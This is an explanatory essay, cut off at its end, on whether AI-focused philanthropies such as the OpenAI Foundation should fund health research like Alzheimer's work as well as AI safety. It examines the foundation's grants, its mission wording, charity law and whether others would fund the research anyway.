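# Should AI-focused philanthropies fund health and other beneficial applications as well as AI safety?

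## The funders and what they have paid for so far

The OpenAI Foundation is the nonprofit that controls OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT. Its mission is to ensure that artificial general intelligence (AGI) benefits all of humanity. OpenAI defines AGI as highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work. In April 2026 the foundation announced its first life sciences programme, on Alzheimer's disease. It was completing more than $100 million in grants to six research institutions to look for the causes of the disease, design drugs against it and improve diagnosis.

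Few people object to charities funding Alzheimer's research, but there is disagreement over whether a foundation with AI in its mission should fund it. Such a foundation could spend all its money on preventing serious harm from advanced AI, a cause with few donors, or it could also fund beneficial uses of AI. In *AI for Alzheimer's*, Jacob Trefethen, who runs the foundation's life sciences programme, gives the foundation's own reasons. He argues that the disease is a huge problem, that it is getting worse as populations age, and that its complexity suits AI. He also regards it as a clear test of what AI can do for human health, because most earlier attempts at treatment have failed. Other funders with money from the AI industry face the same choice, or soon will.

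### Safety, applied work and resilience

AI safety is work to prevent serious harm from advanced AI, whether from systems that escape human control or from people who misuse them. Much of it is research on alignment, the problem of getting an AI system to pursue what people intend. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that studies the risks of advanced AI, launched the Alignment Project, a fund for such research, in July 2025 with more than £15 million. In February 2026 OpenAI promised the project $7.5 million (Business Today, 2026). With OpenAI and other new partners involved, the institute named the first 60 recipients and put total funding at £27 million. OpenAI's promise came from the company, so the foundation's grants below do not include it.

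Applied work uses AI, or pays for the science around it, to produce a direct benefit such as a treatment or a diagnostic test. The foundation's support for the Arc Institute, a research organisation in California, is an example. Arc's researchers expose brain organoids, small clusters of lab-grown human brain tissue, to different combinations of genetic and environmental risk factors. They measure the response, train AI models on the measurements and use the models to choose the next experiments. After enough rounds, they hope to have a causal map of Alzheimer's that drug developers can use to pick targets.

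AI resilience is the OpenAI Foundation's own name for its programme on the challenges that AI brings. Wojciech Zaremba, in *Resilience in the age of AI*, explains the idea by way of fire and electricity. Cities became safe from fire through hydrants, fire departments and building codes, and electricity became safe through insulated wires, breakers and independent testing laboratories. Zaremba, an OpenAI co-founder who now leads the programme, wants similar layers of protection around AI. He recalls that the early OpenAI team thought a good outcome depended mainly on solving alignment. The foundation now considers alignment one part of the job, and it has started with four areas:

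- Bio-resilience: making it harder to create dangerous pathogens, detecting outbreaks early, and improving protective equipment, indoor air cleaning and medical countermeasures.
- Cyber-resilience: protecting important institutions that cannot afford the defences large companies buy.
- AI model safety: independent evaluation of AI models, public infrastructure for checking them in use, and alignment research.
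- Young people: independent research on how AI affects children's learning, development and relationships.

One bio-resilience grant is $17.2 million for SecureBio, a nonprofit building an early warning system for outbreaks. Its staff sequence the genetic material in wastewater and nasal swabs, so they can detect a new pathogen without deciding beforehand what to look for.

Resilience and AI safety therefore overlap only in part. Model safety is part of AI safety. The biological and cyber work counts as AI safety to the extent that it guards against people misusing AI, but a system that catches an engineered virus will also catch a natural one. Bret Taylor, who chairs the foundation's board, names both kinds of outbreak as targets in *Update on the OpenAI Foundation*. Research on children and chatbots mostly concerns more everyday harms. Counting the whole resilience budget as safety spending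 would overstate safety spending by an amount that depends on how the foundation divides the money among the four areas.

### Small beginnings

For most of its history AI safety had too little money for such distinctions to matter much. In January 2015 Elon Musk gave $10 million to the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with catastrophic risks from technology, and the institute used part of it that year to support 37 research projects. In 2016 Open Philanthropy, which gives away the fortune of the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife Cari Tuna, publicly argued that the risks from advanced AI were important, that few other funders were working on them and that a philanthropist could usefully do so. In 2017 it granted $30 million to OpenAI, which was still wholly a nonprofit.

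In those years, the choice of whether to fund causes beyond AI safety involved sums far below a billion dollars. The US National Institutes of Health alone had a budget of about $30 billion in 2015. If Musk's $10 million had gone to medicine, it would have made little difference to medical research, and the small group of people working on AI safety would have lost a large part of their funding.

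OpenAI's nonprofit was a minor grantmaker for years. According to The Next Web's *The OpenAI Foundation plans to spend at least $1 billion this year*, its expenses fell from $51 million in 2018 to $3.3 million in 2019, when OpenAI moved its operations into a for-profit subsidiary. In its tax return for 2024 OpenAI reported about $7.6 million in grants. Even as a minor grantmaker, the nonprofit supported a range of work. The same return lists a study of basic income, research on economic effects, education programmes, and support for charities that work on AI research and safety among its charitable activities since its founding.

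### The funders today

A restructuring in October 2025, which drew a legal dispute over the nonprofit's purposes, changed the amounts. The nonprofit became the OpenAI Foundation, and the operating company became OpenAI Group, a public benefit corporation, which is a for-profit company whose directors must weigh a stated public purpose alongside shareholders' interests. The foundation holds about 26% of OpenAI Group. Its interest was worth about $167 billion at the end of 2025, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Foundation Held About $167 Billion in OpenAI Equity and Share Rights* (2026). Of that, $140.2 billion was equity and $26.8 billion was rights to further shares. The foundation made about $41 million in grants in 2025.

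The foundation also governs OpenAI. It appoints every director of the company and can replace any of them at any time, according to Inside Philanthropy's *12 People to Know at the OpenAI Foundation* (2026), and all but one of the foundation's own directors also vote on the company's board. The foundation's wealth and power both come from its large holding in OpenAI, so it will have less to spend if the company's value falls. The holding is also hard to turn into cash. OpenAI filed confidentially in June 2026 to sell shares to the public but left the timing open.

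The foundation has committed $25 billion of this to its Life Sciences and Curing Diseases programme and its AI Resilience programme, to be spent "in the years ahead". That is about 15% of the holding's value at the end of 2025. In March 2026, the foundation pledged $1 billion in grants over the next year (Fortune, 2026), which Taylor described as a minimum. He divided the money among four areas: life sciences and curing diseases, jobs and economic impact, AI resilience, and community programmes. The $1 billion includes early spending towards the $25 billion.

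A billion dollars is about 0.6% of $167 billion, so on paper the OpenAI Foundation could multiply its safety spending several times without cancelling any medical grants. But it also needs cash and staff, and it has been short of staff. It still had no executive director in June 2026, and a later recruitment notice described its team as small and advertised more than 20 positions, including a head of grant operations and a head for the Alzheimer's programme. While the shortage lasts, health and safety grants compete for staff time at least as much as for money.

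Coefficient Giving, known as Open Philanthropy until November 2025, was the largest philanthropic funder of AI safety for most of the past decade. It also funds health, for reasons that concern how to divide a budget among several causes, of which AI risk is one. Trefethen oversaw more than $500 million in science and health grants there before he joined the OpenAI Foundation. Inside Philanthropy mentions work on a strep A vaccine, sickle-cell screening and omega-3 for malnourished children. None of those projects needed a connection with AI, because Coefficient Giving has no AI mission. The OpenAI Foundation's mission refers to AGI, so Trefethen now has to explain why work on a disease falls under it.

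Anthropic, which makes the Claude models and competes with OpenAI, announced the Anthropic Public Benefit Fund in October 2026. The company plans to give the fund 5% of its shares if its stockholders approve. Its co-founders have separately made a voluntary, revocable pledge to give away 80% of their equity. Neither promise comes with a budget yet. If Anthropic were worth $500 billion, 5% of its shares would be worth $25 billion, as much as the OpenAI Foundation has committed to its two main programmes together.

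The funders that concentrate on risk are much smaller. The Future of Life Institute, which received Musk's gift in 2015, makes grants and does public advocacy. The Survival and Flourishing Fund mainly distributes the money of Jaan Tallinn, a founding engineer of Skype, and grants tens of millions of dollars a year. Single grants in this field can be a thousandth the size of the OpenAI Foundation's first round of Alzheimer's funding. Founders Pledge, which advises entrepreneurs on their giving, lists $100,000 for the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, to pay for polling and press work in defence of the country's position on AI safety.

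### What the OpenAI Foundation has funded

The Alzheimer's money goes to five lines of work. The first is Arc's causal map. In the second, researchers at the University of Washington's Institute for Protein Design will use AI to design candidate drugs and work with neurologists at Mass General Brigham in Boston on testing. Other grants support open datasets on how drugs act and how the disease progresses, and work with the University of California, San Francisco on new biomarkers, which are measurable signs, in blood or elsewhere, of a disease or its response to a drug. The fifth is testing treatments that are off patent or were never patented, such as lithium orotate and an older shingles vaccine, using AI to help interpret patient data. Trefethen expects some of the experiments to fail.

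In September, *Public Data for Health* (Mahajan and Trefethen, 2026) announced the second science programme, which provides more than $125 million for scientific datasets that any researcher can use. OpenADMET, one of the recipients, will measure how the body absorbs and distributes small molecules, then run blind competitions to see whose AI models predict the results best. CTD Commons will try to acquire and publish the regulatory files of failed drug programmes, including the developers' correspondence with the US Food and Drug Administration.

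Another grant, of $40 million, goes to the University of North Carolina (UNC) for a project on personalised cancer vaccines. To make such a vaccine, scientists sequence a patient's tumour and predict which abnormal protein fragments appear on the surface of its cells, so that the vaccine can train the immune system to attack them. They rely on prediction because measuring the fragments directly is difficult and expensive. UNC will make the direct measurements across hundreds of tumours, test how strongly the immune system reacts to each fragment, and publish the data for others to train models on. Mahajan and Trefethen list the project among the Public Data for Health grants, so the $40 million is already included in the $125 million.

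The People-First AI Fund, by contrast, gives mostly unrestricted grants to American community organisations. Its first $50 million went to 208 organisations in December 2025 ($40.5 million) and later to six more ($9.5 million), according to the OpenAI Foundation's *Update on the People-First AI Fund*. Five of the six work in health. Every Cure, for example, uses AI to score about 3,000 approved drugs against some 18,500 diseases to look for new uses for them, while Dollar For helps poor patients get hospital bills forgiven. The sixth, the Lenfest Institute, trains local journalists to use AI. A second fund of $50 million followed in October 2026 for community services, arts and journalism. The 163 grantees listed in the OpenAI Foundation's *Supporting Communities* (2026) include the Nashville Jazz Workshop, which wants to make its concert archive searchable. Grantees may use any company's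 AI products, or none.

There is also an initial $250 million for a programme on jobs and the economy, and more than $130 million for AI resilience. Zaremba wrote in June that the foundation was still completing the resilience grants, and he named no recipients.

| Date | Programme | Amount | Recipients or purpose | Safety or health? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| December 2025 | People-First AI Fund, first round, first wave | $40.5 million | 208 community organisations, unrestricted | Cannot be assigned |
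| April 2026 | AI for Alzheimer's | More than $100 million | Six research institutions | Health |
| Spring 2026 | Jobs and economic futures | $250 million (initial commitment) | Work and economic security | Neither |
| June 2026 | AI resilience | More than $130 million (grants in preparation) | Biosecurity, cybersecurity, model safety, young people | Partly safety; no division given |
| June 2026 | People-First AI Fund, first round, second wave | $9.5 million | Five health organisations, one in journalism | Partly health; no division given |
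| 2026 | SecureBio (possibly within the $130 million) | $17.2 million | Early detection of outbreaks | Some of both |
| September 2026 | Public Data for Health | More than $125 million | Open scientific datasets | Health |
| September 2026 | UNC cancer vaccine data (within the $125 million) | $40 million | Measurements on hundreds of tumours | Health |
| October 2026 | People-First AI Fund, second round | $50 million | 163 nonprofits in services, arts and journalism | Neither |

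The two science programmes provide at least $225 million that clearly counts as health funding. There is no comparable figure for safety. Counting the entire resilience programme as safety would give about $130 million, and counting only model safety would give less, by an unknown amount. However, Zaremba considers the economic effects of AI part of the broader resilience agenda, although the foundation runs that work as a separate programme. Including its $250 million for jobs would bring resilience to about $380 million, well ahead of health. Critics and defenders of the foundation can therefore both cite its own figures, and they should say which definition they are using.

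The People-First grants do little to settle the question. Health was one of the strongest themes in the first wave, but the $40.5 million was unrestricted, so recipients decide how to spend it and none of it can clearly be counted as health funding. Most of the $9.5 million probably went to health, given who received it.

A larger uncertainty is that these programme totals leave out some grants the foundation has approved. According to TMTPost's *OpenAI非营利基金会资产达1670亿美元，成为美国资产规模最大的慈善机构*, a brief Chinese news report of 4 December 2026, the foundation had approved $1 billion in grants over the previous eight months and had paid out several hundred million dollars. The 2026 entries in the table come to about $665 million without double counting, so perhaps a third of the approved money is not linked to any programme here. The comparison is rough, since several of the announced sums are minimums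 and the jobs commitment may run for more than a year. The missing third could still put resilience ahead of health, or double health's lead.

The $25 billion is even harder to classify, because the foundation has promised it to curing diseases and AI resilience together and has not published how it will divide the money. It could keep its promise by spending $24 billion on disease and $1 billion on resilience, or the reverse. It has not published an end date either.

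## Whether health research falls within a mission about AI

The OpenAI Foundation may spend its money only on its mission, which is to ensure that AGI benefits all of humanity. Whether it should pay for Alzheimer's research depends partly on how that mission is interpreted. On the narrower "steering" reading, the foundation's job is to influence how companies build and control AGI so that its arrival goes well. The broader "sharing" reading includes that job but adds spreading the benefits of AI widely, including through medicine. The dispute is about grants that only the sharing reading allows.

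### OpenAI's wording since 2015

When OpenAI launched in December 2015, its founders said they wanted to advance digital intelligence for the benefit of humanity as a whole. OpenAI's *Initial Registration Form* (2017), a filing with California's charity regulator, repeats that goal and adds the aims of helping the world build safe AI and seeing its benefits "as widely and evenly distributed as possible". The safety aim fits the steering reading and the distribution aim fits the sharing reading, so both readings go back to OpenAI's early years.

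A nonprofit's certificate of incorporation has more legal weight than its announcements, because it fixes the purposes for which the nonprofit can use its property. In the 2015 certificate, the founders gave OpenAI the specific purpose of funding "research, development and distribution of technology related to artificial intelligence", without mentioning AGI or safety. They irrevocably dedicated the corporation's property to the certificate's purposes, and the bylaws allowed grants only for those purposes. Under this wording, OpenAI could have given hospitals free AI software, since that would be distributing technology. Paying for a drug that scientists design with AI is harder to call "distribution", because the drug is a product of the technology.

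OpenAI later rewrote the certificate, giving it the present mission about AGI as its purpose. Not For Private Gain's *An Open Letter*, which opposes OpenAI's restructuring, quotes this newer purpose and takes the steering reading, arguing that the nonprofit's control over how OpenAI develops AGI is central to it. But the rewritten certificate also lets the corporation support the safe distribution of the technology and its associated benefits. That helps the sharing reading, because a medicine that researchers discover with AI is more naturally a benefit of AI than a piece of AI technology. The clause is only a permission, however, and does not oblige the foundation to fund medicine.

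The OpenAI Charter, a 2018 statement of principles, is closer to the steering reading. In it, OpenAI promised that if a safety-conscious rival came close to building AGI first, OpenAI would stop competing with it and start helping it. This promise makes sense only if the goal is for AGI to turn out well, whoever builds it. OpenAI also promised to use any influence over AGI's deployment for everyone's benefit. That is a commitment about distribution, but it concerns OpenAI's influence over AGI, so it would be odd to read it as a plan for medical grants.

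The Commission to Advise OpenAI's Nonprofit (2025) gave the fullest statement of the sharing reading in July 2025. OpenAI had appointed the commission's five members that spring, and over three months they consulted more than 500 people and 100 organisations. They urged the nonprofit to move "beyond harm reduction to benefit construction" and listed ten priorities. Their suggestions included tools for frontline health workers, research on young people's mental health, art cooperatives and long-term funding for advances in health and science. Safety was the seventh priority, and for it they recommended paying for independent safety research and for trusted outsiders to test AI systems for weaknesses.

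Their report is weak evidence of what the mission means. OpenAI asked them how its philanthropy could address "long-term systemic issues", so their task assumed a broad charitable programme. They also had no power to change the certificate.

OpenAI's tax filings have raised further suspicion. Its *Return of Organization Exempt From Income Tax* for 2023 described its mission as building AI that "safely benefits humanity". OpenAI later dropped the commitment to safety from its mission statement, according to a critical article from The Fletcher School at Tufts University. The change may reflect OpenAI's priorities, but the description on a tax form does not alter the legal purpose in the certificate.

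Critics of health grants usually underestimate how well the record supports the view that sharing AI's benefits is part of the mission. OpenAI included wide distribution among its aims years before it had any money for medicine. But its founders first proposed distributing AI itself, so the case for a medical grant is stronger when AI is essential to the work.

### The argument that health is off mission

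Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI, made the argument against health grants in *OpenAI Moves To Complete Potentially The Largest Theft In Human History* (October 2025). He was responding to the restructuring and to the promise of $25 billion for curing diseases and AI resilience. He called health a worthy cause, said he was happy to see the money go there, and still judged it "highly off mission". He left some of his reasoning implicit. In full, it runs roughly as follows:

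1. A nonprofit should spend its money on the purpose for which its founders created it, even when other causes are also good.
2. OpenAI's purpose is to make AGI go well for humanity.
3. Whether AGI goes well depends mainly on whether people can build very capable systems safely and keep them under control.
4. Better diagnosis and new drugs do little to change that.
5. Health grants therefore do not serve the purpose, whatever good they do.

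The law supports the first premise, and there is also a moral reason for it, which is that people gave OpenAI money and years of work because of its stated purpose. Twelve former employees argued in an April 2025 court brief that the nonprofit structure had helped recruit staff who believed they were building AI for humanity. Tax exemption adds less to the argument than it may seem to, since a medical charity would also have received it.

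The third premise is easier to dispute. Suppose a company built a perfectly safe AGI and its owners kept nearly all the gains. The steering would have made AGI safe, but the AGI would not have benefited *all* of humanity. So the mission has to include distributing the gains. A critic can accept this and still object to medical grants, because the foundation could address distribution more directly through the ownership of AI companies, the price of access to AI or public policy. New Alzheimer's treatments would help only the people with the disease who could get them.

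Some funders reject the fourth premise and believe that useful applications can affect how safely AI develops. If they are right, certain health grants would fit even the steering reading, but funders would have to justify those grants by their effect on AI risk, not by their health benefits alone.

Mowshowitz also criticises the resilience programme. He thinks much of it is worth doing but unlikely to determine how AGI turns out, and he complained that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had described it so broadly that it could include almost anything. Moving the foundation's money from health to resilience would not alone satisfy someone who accepts his argument.

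Legal scholars had raised a related objection in April 2025, when OpenAI was planning for its nonprofit to give up control of the company and run charitable programmes in fields such as health care, education and science. Rose Chan Loui, who directs a centre on philanthropy at UCLA's law school, said OpenAI evidently intended to make the nonprofit "a typical corporate foundation". She agreed that such a foundation could do a lot of good, but considered the change an abandonment of the original purpose or, at best, a big stretch. Her colleague Michael Dorff could not think of any sum that would let the nonprofit pursue its mission better than controlling a leading AI company did. A former OpenAI employee asked what price a hypothetical nonprofit, with the mission of making nuclear technology benefit humanity, should have accepted in 1943 for a controlling interest in the Manhattan Project.

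These critics were objecting to a plan for the nonprofit to give up control of OpenAI in exchange for money. OpenAI dropped that plan in May 2025, and the foundation kept the power to appoint and remove the company's directors. That power distinguishes it from a typical corporate foundation, even if it also pays for Alzheimer's research. Chan Loui's criticism that funding health work stretches the foundation's purpose still applies.

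The stronger criticism would apply again if the foundation did not control the company in practice. Robert Weissman of Public Citizen, an American consumer group, calls that control illusory and sees no evidence that the nonprofit has ever imposed its values on the company. The nonprofit's board did dismiss Altman in November 2023, but he was back within days. If Weissman is right, the foundation mostly makes grants, and its choice of grants matters much more.

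### Taylor's two-part mission

In his March 2026 update, Taylor divided the foundation's mission into two parts. The first is using AI to solve humanity's hardest problems and improve people's lives, and the second is preparing for the challenges AI brings and making society resilient to them. He listed medical breakthroughs first among the benefits he expects, and wrote that belief in such benefits has guided OpenAI since its founding. The 2017 filing supports him on distributing benefits in general, but OpenAI did not promise medical research in it.

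Taylor does not explain why the mission needs both parts, but a defender of the foundation could offer a reason. The foundation already steers AGI through its control of OpenAI, including a committee that can stop a model's release. Using that power requires no grant money, so the foundation can use grants to spread benefits. This fairly answers the charge that the foundation neglects safety by funding health, but it does not show that health is part of the mission. Control over OpenAI also gives the foundation no control over Google or Anthropic, whereas grants for published safety research could help all three companies.

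OpenAI's lawyers had earlier defended a broad mission in the company's *Response to Petition for Attorney General Action* (2025). They told California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, that the restructuring would let the nonprofit expand its work in health, education, public services and scientific discovery. As examples of work that fit the mission, they cited an AI tutor from Khan Academy and Be My Eyes, an app that uses GPT-4 to help blind people. These examples fit OpenAI's original purpose better than the medical research that followed, because people use the AI directly. Patients in an Alzheimer's programme might instead receive, many years later, a drug that scientists had found with AI's help.

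### Five test grants

Under the steering reading, a grant falls within the mission if its purpose is to change how people build, control or deploy advanced AI. The sharing reading also includes grants that help people benefit from AI.

| Grant | Steering reading | Sharing reading |
|---|---|---|
| Food bank | Fails | Fails |
| Malaria nets bought without AI | Fails | Fails |
| Open drug-chemistry dataset | Fails | Passes |
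| Pandemic detection | Passes only if steering includes defence against misuse | Passes if AI improves detection, or if defence against misuse counts |
| Independent model testing | Passes | Passes |

Model testing is the simplest case. Testers find out what a model can do and how it behaves, and their findings can lead a company to change or delay the model.

The two readings differ most clearly on the chemistry dataset, which is modelled on the foundation's grant to OpenADMET. Such data could bring medicines to patients sooner, but it doesn't give anyone more control over advanced AI. The same is true of the Alzheimer's and cancer vaccine programmes.

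Pandemic detection is harder to classify because sequencing wastewater does not change any AI system. A grant for it fits a mission of steering AI only if steering includes protecting people against those who use AI to design a pathogen.

A health program can be valuable without fitting a mission about AI. Malaria nets are one of the best-tested ways to save lives cheaply, but they fail on both readings because they have nothing to do with AI. A foundation that follows the sharing reading could therefore fund a speculative AI project against one disease but have to refuse a proven remedy for another. That restriction would make no sense if the foundation's only aim were to save as many lives as possible. The foundation can defend it only by appeal to its mission, so the mission limits health spending as well as permitting it.

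It reads the mission too broadly to count any charitable gift as sharing the benefits of AI because the OpenAI Foundation's wealth comes from an AI company. That reading would allow every charitable gift, including bed nets and food banks, and OpenAI's founders would have had no reason to write a specific purpose into its certificate of incorporation. Sharing AI wealth does have moral appeal. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, once wrote that if OpenAI succeeded, all but a fraction of the value would go back to the world. The Commission to Advise OpenAI's Nonprofit similarly suggested an AI dividend for a region where automation had displaced workers.

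Some of the foundation's grants come close to that line. Its community funds support groups that may not use AI at all, including arts organisations. Taylor argues that such groups are well placed to help people navigate the changes AI brings, which is true of some recipients but would be hard to show for others. These grants are easier to criticise as outside the mission than the medical research is. The Alzheimer's programme's tests of existing treatments, such as lithium orotate, are also open to this criticism because AI only helps interpret the patient data.

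### What charity law adds

American tax law defines charitable purposes broadly enough to include promoting health, so Alzheimer's research would easily qualify. The specific purpose in a nonprofit's own certificate of incorporation limits it more tightly. A charity whose sole purpose is protecting redwood forests cannot decide to run a hospital, even though running a hospital is also charitable. Within the specific purpose, directors have wide discretion. OpenAI's bylaws gave its board "ultimate control over all grants", and courts are generally reluctant to replace directors' reasonable judgements with their own. Because the foundation's purpose is so loosely worded, a court would probably stop a grant only if it were far from AI.

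Very few people could bring the case to court. A charity's beneficiaries usually have no right to sue over how it spends its money, and here the beneficiaries are all of humanity. The state attorney general represents them instead, as Delaware's attorney general, Kathy Jennings, explained in *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (Delaware Department of Justice, 2025). OpenAI's nonprofit is a Delaware corporation, but California's attorney general also supervises it because it operates and holds charitable assets in California.

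If directors want to abandon the original purpose, they may need a court to apply *cy pres*, a doctrine that lets it redirect a charity's assets to a purpose close to the original. For example, a court might let a fund for patients with an eradicated disease help people with a similar one. Traditionally, the directors must first show that the original purpose has become illegal, impossible or impracticable. Dorff called this burden very steep, and the foundation could hardly meet it, because the work of making AGI benefit humanity plainly isn't finished. The foundation therefore cannot use cy pres to turn itself into a medical charity. It has to argue that AI-related health work already falls within its purpose.

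The nonprofit that ran Queen of Angels Hospital in Los Angeles planned to lease out the hospital and spend the rent on clinics for the poor. In 1977, a California appeal court accepted that it could spend some of its money on other things, but would not let it abandon its main purpose of running a hospital. By that logic, health grants would be much easier to defend as an addition to the OpenAI Foundation's work on AGI than as a replacement for it. The comparison is imperfect because OpenAI's purpose is vaguer than running a hospital, and the two sides dispute whether California or Delaware law applies.

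In the 1990s Blue Cross of California, a nonprofit health insurer, moved most of its business into a for-profit company, WellPoint. This is the best-known precedent for what happens to a nonprofit's charitable assets after such a conversion. Following pressure from regulators and consumer groups, the conversion endowed two foundations, the California Endowment and the California HealthCare Foundation, with $3.2 billion in 1996. Neither sells insurance, but both work on health, so the assets stayed in the same field even though they now fund different activities.

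A coalition of nonprofits, labour leaders and foundations cited the health conversions of the 1990s in its *Petition to Attorney General re OpenAI* (2025), which asked Bonta to intervene. OpenAI's lawyers replied that the comparison failed because OpenAI's nonprofit was not converting into anything and the earlier cases relied on laws specific to health facilities. They had a point about the law, but Blue Cross is still a useful guide to purpose. If an insurer's charitable wealth could pay for many kinds of health work, an AI nonprofit's wealth could reasonably pay for many kinds of AI work, including AI research on disease. Health spending that doesn't involve AI, such as buying malaria nets, would be harder to justify by this precedent.

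Two of the five members of OpenAI's commission, Robert Ross and Daniel Zingale, had been senior executives at the California Endowment, which the Blue Cross conversion created. Their experience in health and community philanthropy may help explain why the commission recommended so much of it.

### The attorneys general's terms

Both attorneys general allowed the restructuring in October 2025, on conditions. The main ones are in the California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025) and in Delaware's announcement:

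- The foundation keeps its mission, and its board must carry out its charitable purpose in accordance with the certificate.
- OpenAI Group has the same mission. On safety and security its directors must consider only the mission, and may not consider shareholders' financial interests.
- The foundation's Safety and Security Committee can halt the release of a model, even one that meets the company's own risk thresholds.
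- OpenAI Group must give the foundation reasonable access to its models, research and staff without charge. If the two disagree about what the foundation needs, the foundation's board decides.
- Members of the foundation's Mission and Strategy Committee must be available to meet Bonta's office twice a year, and he must have 21 days' notice before the foundation agrees to a change in the company's control or mission.
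- Within a year, at least two of the foundation's directors must not sit on the company's board.

Neither state limited which subjects the foundation can fund. The foundation has no minimum for safety spending or maximum for health spending, and it does not need approval for a new programme. Jennings said she had secured "primacy" for safety, and the terms she obtained put this into effect through the boards and the safety committee. A critic might argue that primacy means safety should also come first in the grant budget, but Jennings attached no spending rule to it.

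Jennings also named faster medical research among the benefits she hoped the technology would bring. She was talking about AI in general, so her comment only modestly supports medical grants, but it shows that a regulator responsible for protecting the mission saw medicine as one way AI could benefit humanity. The requirement to follow the certificate gives both states grounds to object if the foundation moves well outside its purpose. They might object to funding for a food bank network, but probably not to an AI programme on Alzheimer's.

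Even opponents of the restructuring have focused on decisions about AI models. Not For Private Gain's *Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring* (2025) called the outcome contrary to OpenAI's mission but much better than the original plan. It gave most weight to the rule that directors consider only the mission on safety matters, which a September 2026 follow-up still called the most important concession.

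### Musk's lawsuit

Elon Musk, a co-founder of OpenAI and an early donor, claimed in federal court that its leaders had broken a charitable trust, a legal duty to use donations for their intended purpose, by turning the organisation into a for-profit business. OpenAI's lawyers answered that he had donated without conditions, so he had no trust to enforce, as Michigan Public (2026) reported. If Musk had won, the court could have ordered OpenAI and Microsoft to pay up to $150 billion into the foundation, but that would not have settled how the foundation should divide its money between safety and health.

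In May 2026, after three weeks of testimony, the nine jurors took two hours to reject Musk's claims. They found that he had sued after the three-year limit had passed, according to Fortune (2026). Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers agreed and dismissed the claims. The jurors did not decide whether anyone had broken a charitable trust. Musk said he would appeal to the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states (Law360's *OpenAI Beats Musk Suit Over For-Profit Restructuring*), though the judge had suggested that an appeal would be difficult. OpenAI therefore won without a ruling on what its mission requires, so neither side in the dispute over health grants can cite the verdict in support.

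### Anthropic's fund

Anthropic has avoided most of these legal questions by choosing to set up its Public Benefit Fund as a limited liability company (LLC) that it wholly owns. The company explains in *Investing in the public benefit* (2026) that it preferred an LLC to a tax-exempt charity so that it could move between different kinds of giving, such as large donations to traditional nonprofits and direct payments to particular groups of people. The only firm restriction in the announcement is that the fund will not use its Anthropic shares to pay for lobbying or political giving.

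An LLC of this kind has no fixed charitable purpose, so it could make all five test grants, including those for the food bank and the nets. Anthropic could compare safety and health on their merits, without having to show that a cure is related to AI. For now, Anthropic keeps its applied biomedical research and its safety research inside the company because it expects both to have commercial value as well as public benefit.

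This freedom leaves outsiders with little control over the fund. Anthropic can change the fund's priorities without going to court, and an attorney general can't enforce a charitable purpose until the money reaches a charity. Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, like OpenAI Group, but under Delaware law only shareholders can sue to make its directors weigh the public purpose. The public has more protection if the OpenAI Foundation chooses grants badly, though the foundation also has less freedom to choose the best ones.

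## Whether someone else would pay for the health research

Health research may fall within the OpenAI Foundation's mission and still be a poor use of its money if a drug company or government would have paid for it anyway. A grant's counterfactual impact is the difference between what happens with the grant and what would have happened without it. If the foundation pays for a trial that a company was about to start, patients gain little and the company saves money.

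Nobody can observe what would have happened without a grant, so grantmakers often look instead at neglectedness, which is how little money and effort a problem receives from others relative to its importance. Problems that involve public goods are often neglected. A public good, such as a published dataset or a lower risk of catastrophe, is something that many people can benefit from at once and that is hard to withhold from anyone. Markets supply too little of these goods because people can benefit without paying.

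Neglectedness was part of the case for AI safety from the start. In 2016, Karnofsky made Open Philanthropy's case for entering the field in *Potential Risks from Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. The only other large private funder he knew of was Elon Musk, who was by then concentrating on OpenAI and giving it significant funding.

### The argument for funding safety alone

One reader of Mowshowitz's post on the restructuring applied the same test to OpenAI's promise of $25 billion. The reader wanted AI to speed up medicine, but wrote "I don't see why we need a non-profit to fund that", since the companies using AI in medicine would profit from it. Safety, by contrast, did not have "a whole lot of other funders lining up". Step by step, the argument is:

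1. A foundation should pay for valuable work that others will not pay for.
2. Companies and governments will pay for AI in medicine.
3. Few others will pay for AI safety.
4. The foundation's money therefore belongs in safety.

Most grantmakers would accept the opening principle. The claims about medicine and safety are harder to accept as stated, because other funders will pay for only some kinds of work in each field.

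### What drug companies pay for

Companies do pay for some AI medicine. Insilico Medicine announced in September 2026 that it had dosed the first patient in a Phase 3 trial of rentosertib, its AI-discovered drug for lung scarring. Phase 3 trials are the large, expensive studies that usually come before a regulator's decision. Insilico has a reason to pay for one because it can sell the drug under patent if it works. In *Why We Fund Both Progress and Safety*, which explains Coefficient Giving's reasoning, Berger and Oehlsen make the same point about the new weight-loss drugs, which large companies developed because they expected to profit. A foundation would add little by funding more work on either kind of drug.

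Companies have less reason to pay for trials of off-patent drugs. If a company spent $100 million proving that an old, cheap pill slows Alzheimer's disease, any generic manufacturer could then sell the pill, and the company would struggle to recover its money. The same problem applies to the OpenAI Foundation's tests of lithium orotate and an older shingles vaccine. These tests are a weak fit for an AI mission, but they are among the foundation's strongest health grants when judged by whether someone else would pay.

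Diseases of the poor are a second gap in funding, because patients who cannot pay do not attract investment. Coefficient Giving has supported late-stage trials of a tuberculosis vaccine and a malaria vaccine for this reason. The OpenAI Foundation may also fund work on these diseases. Its recruitment notice, *Program Director, High-Burden Diseases*, lists them among the first three areas of its life sciences programme, but the foundation has not announced any grants for them.

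Alzheimer's already attracts substantial funding. Eisai, Biogen and Eli Lilly sell drugs that modestly slow it, and a better one would earn billions of dollars. The US National Institutes of Health (NIH) spends nearly $4 billion a year on Alzheimer's and related dementias. The foundation's $100 million is less than 3% of that, so the programme's value depends on which parts of the field it funds. AI-designed candidate drugs are the part companies are most likely to fund themselves.

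Companies can neglect some research even on diseases that are profitable to treat, because a patent's term starts when the company files, years before it can sell the treatment. Teslo points out in *The Forgotten Files Project*, a 2025 policy proposal, that any delay before approval therefore shortens the time in which the company can sell without competition. A trial of Alzheimer's prevention may have to follow healthy people for a decade, which would use up half of a 20-year patent. Companies have good reason to prefer quicker trials in people who are already ill.

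The reader who objected to health grants also argued that regulation is what slows medicine down, so AI-assisted cures would arrive only after AI had become dangerous. Rentosertib gives this some support, since its lead investigator expects approval to take another three or four years if the trial goes well. But the objection applies more to slow projects than to health research as a whole, and one of the foundation's grants funds an attempt to shorten the regulatory process.

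### OpenADMET: data that every drug company needs

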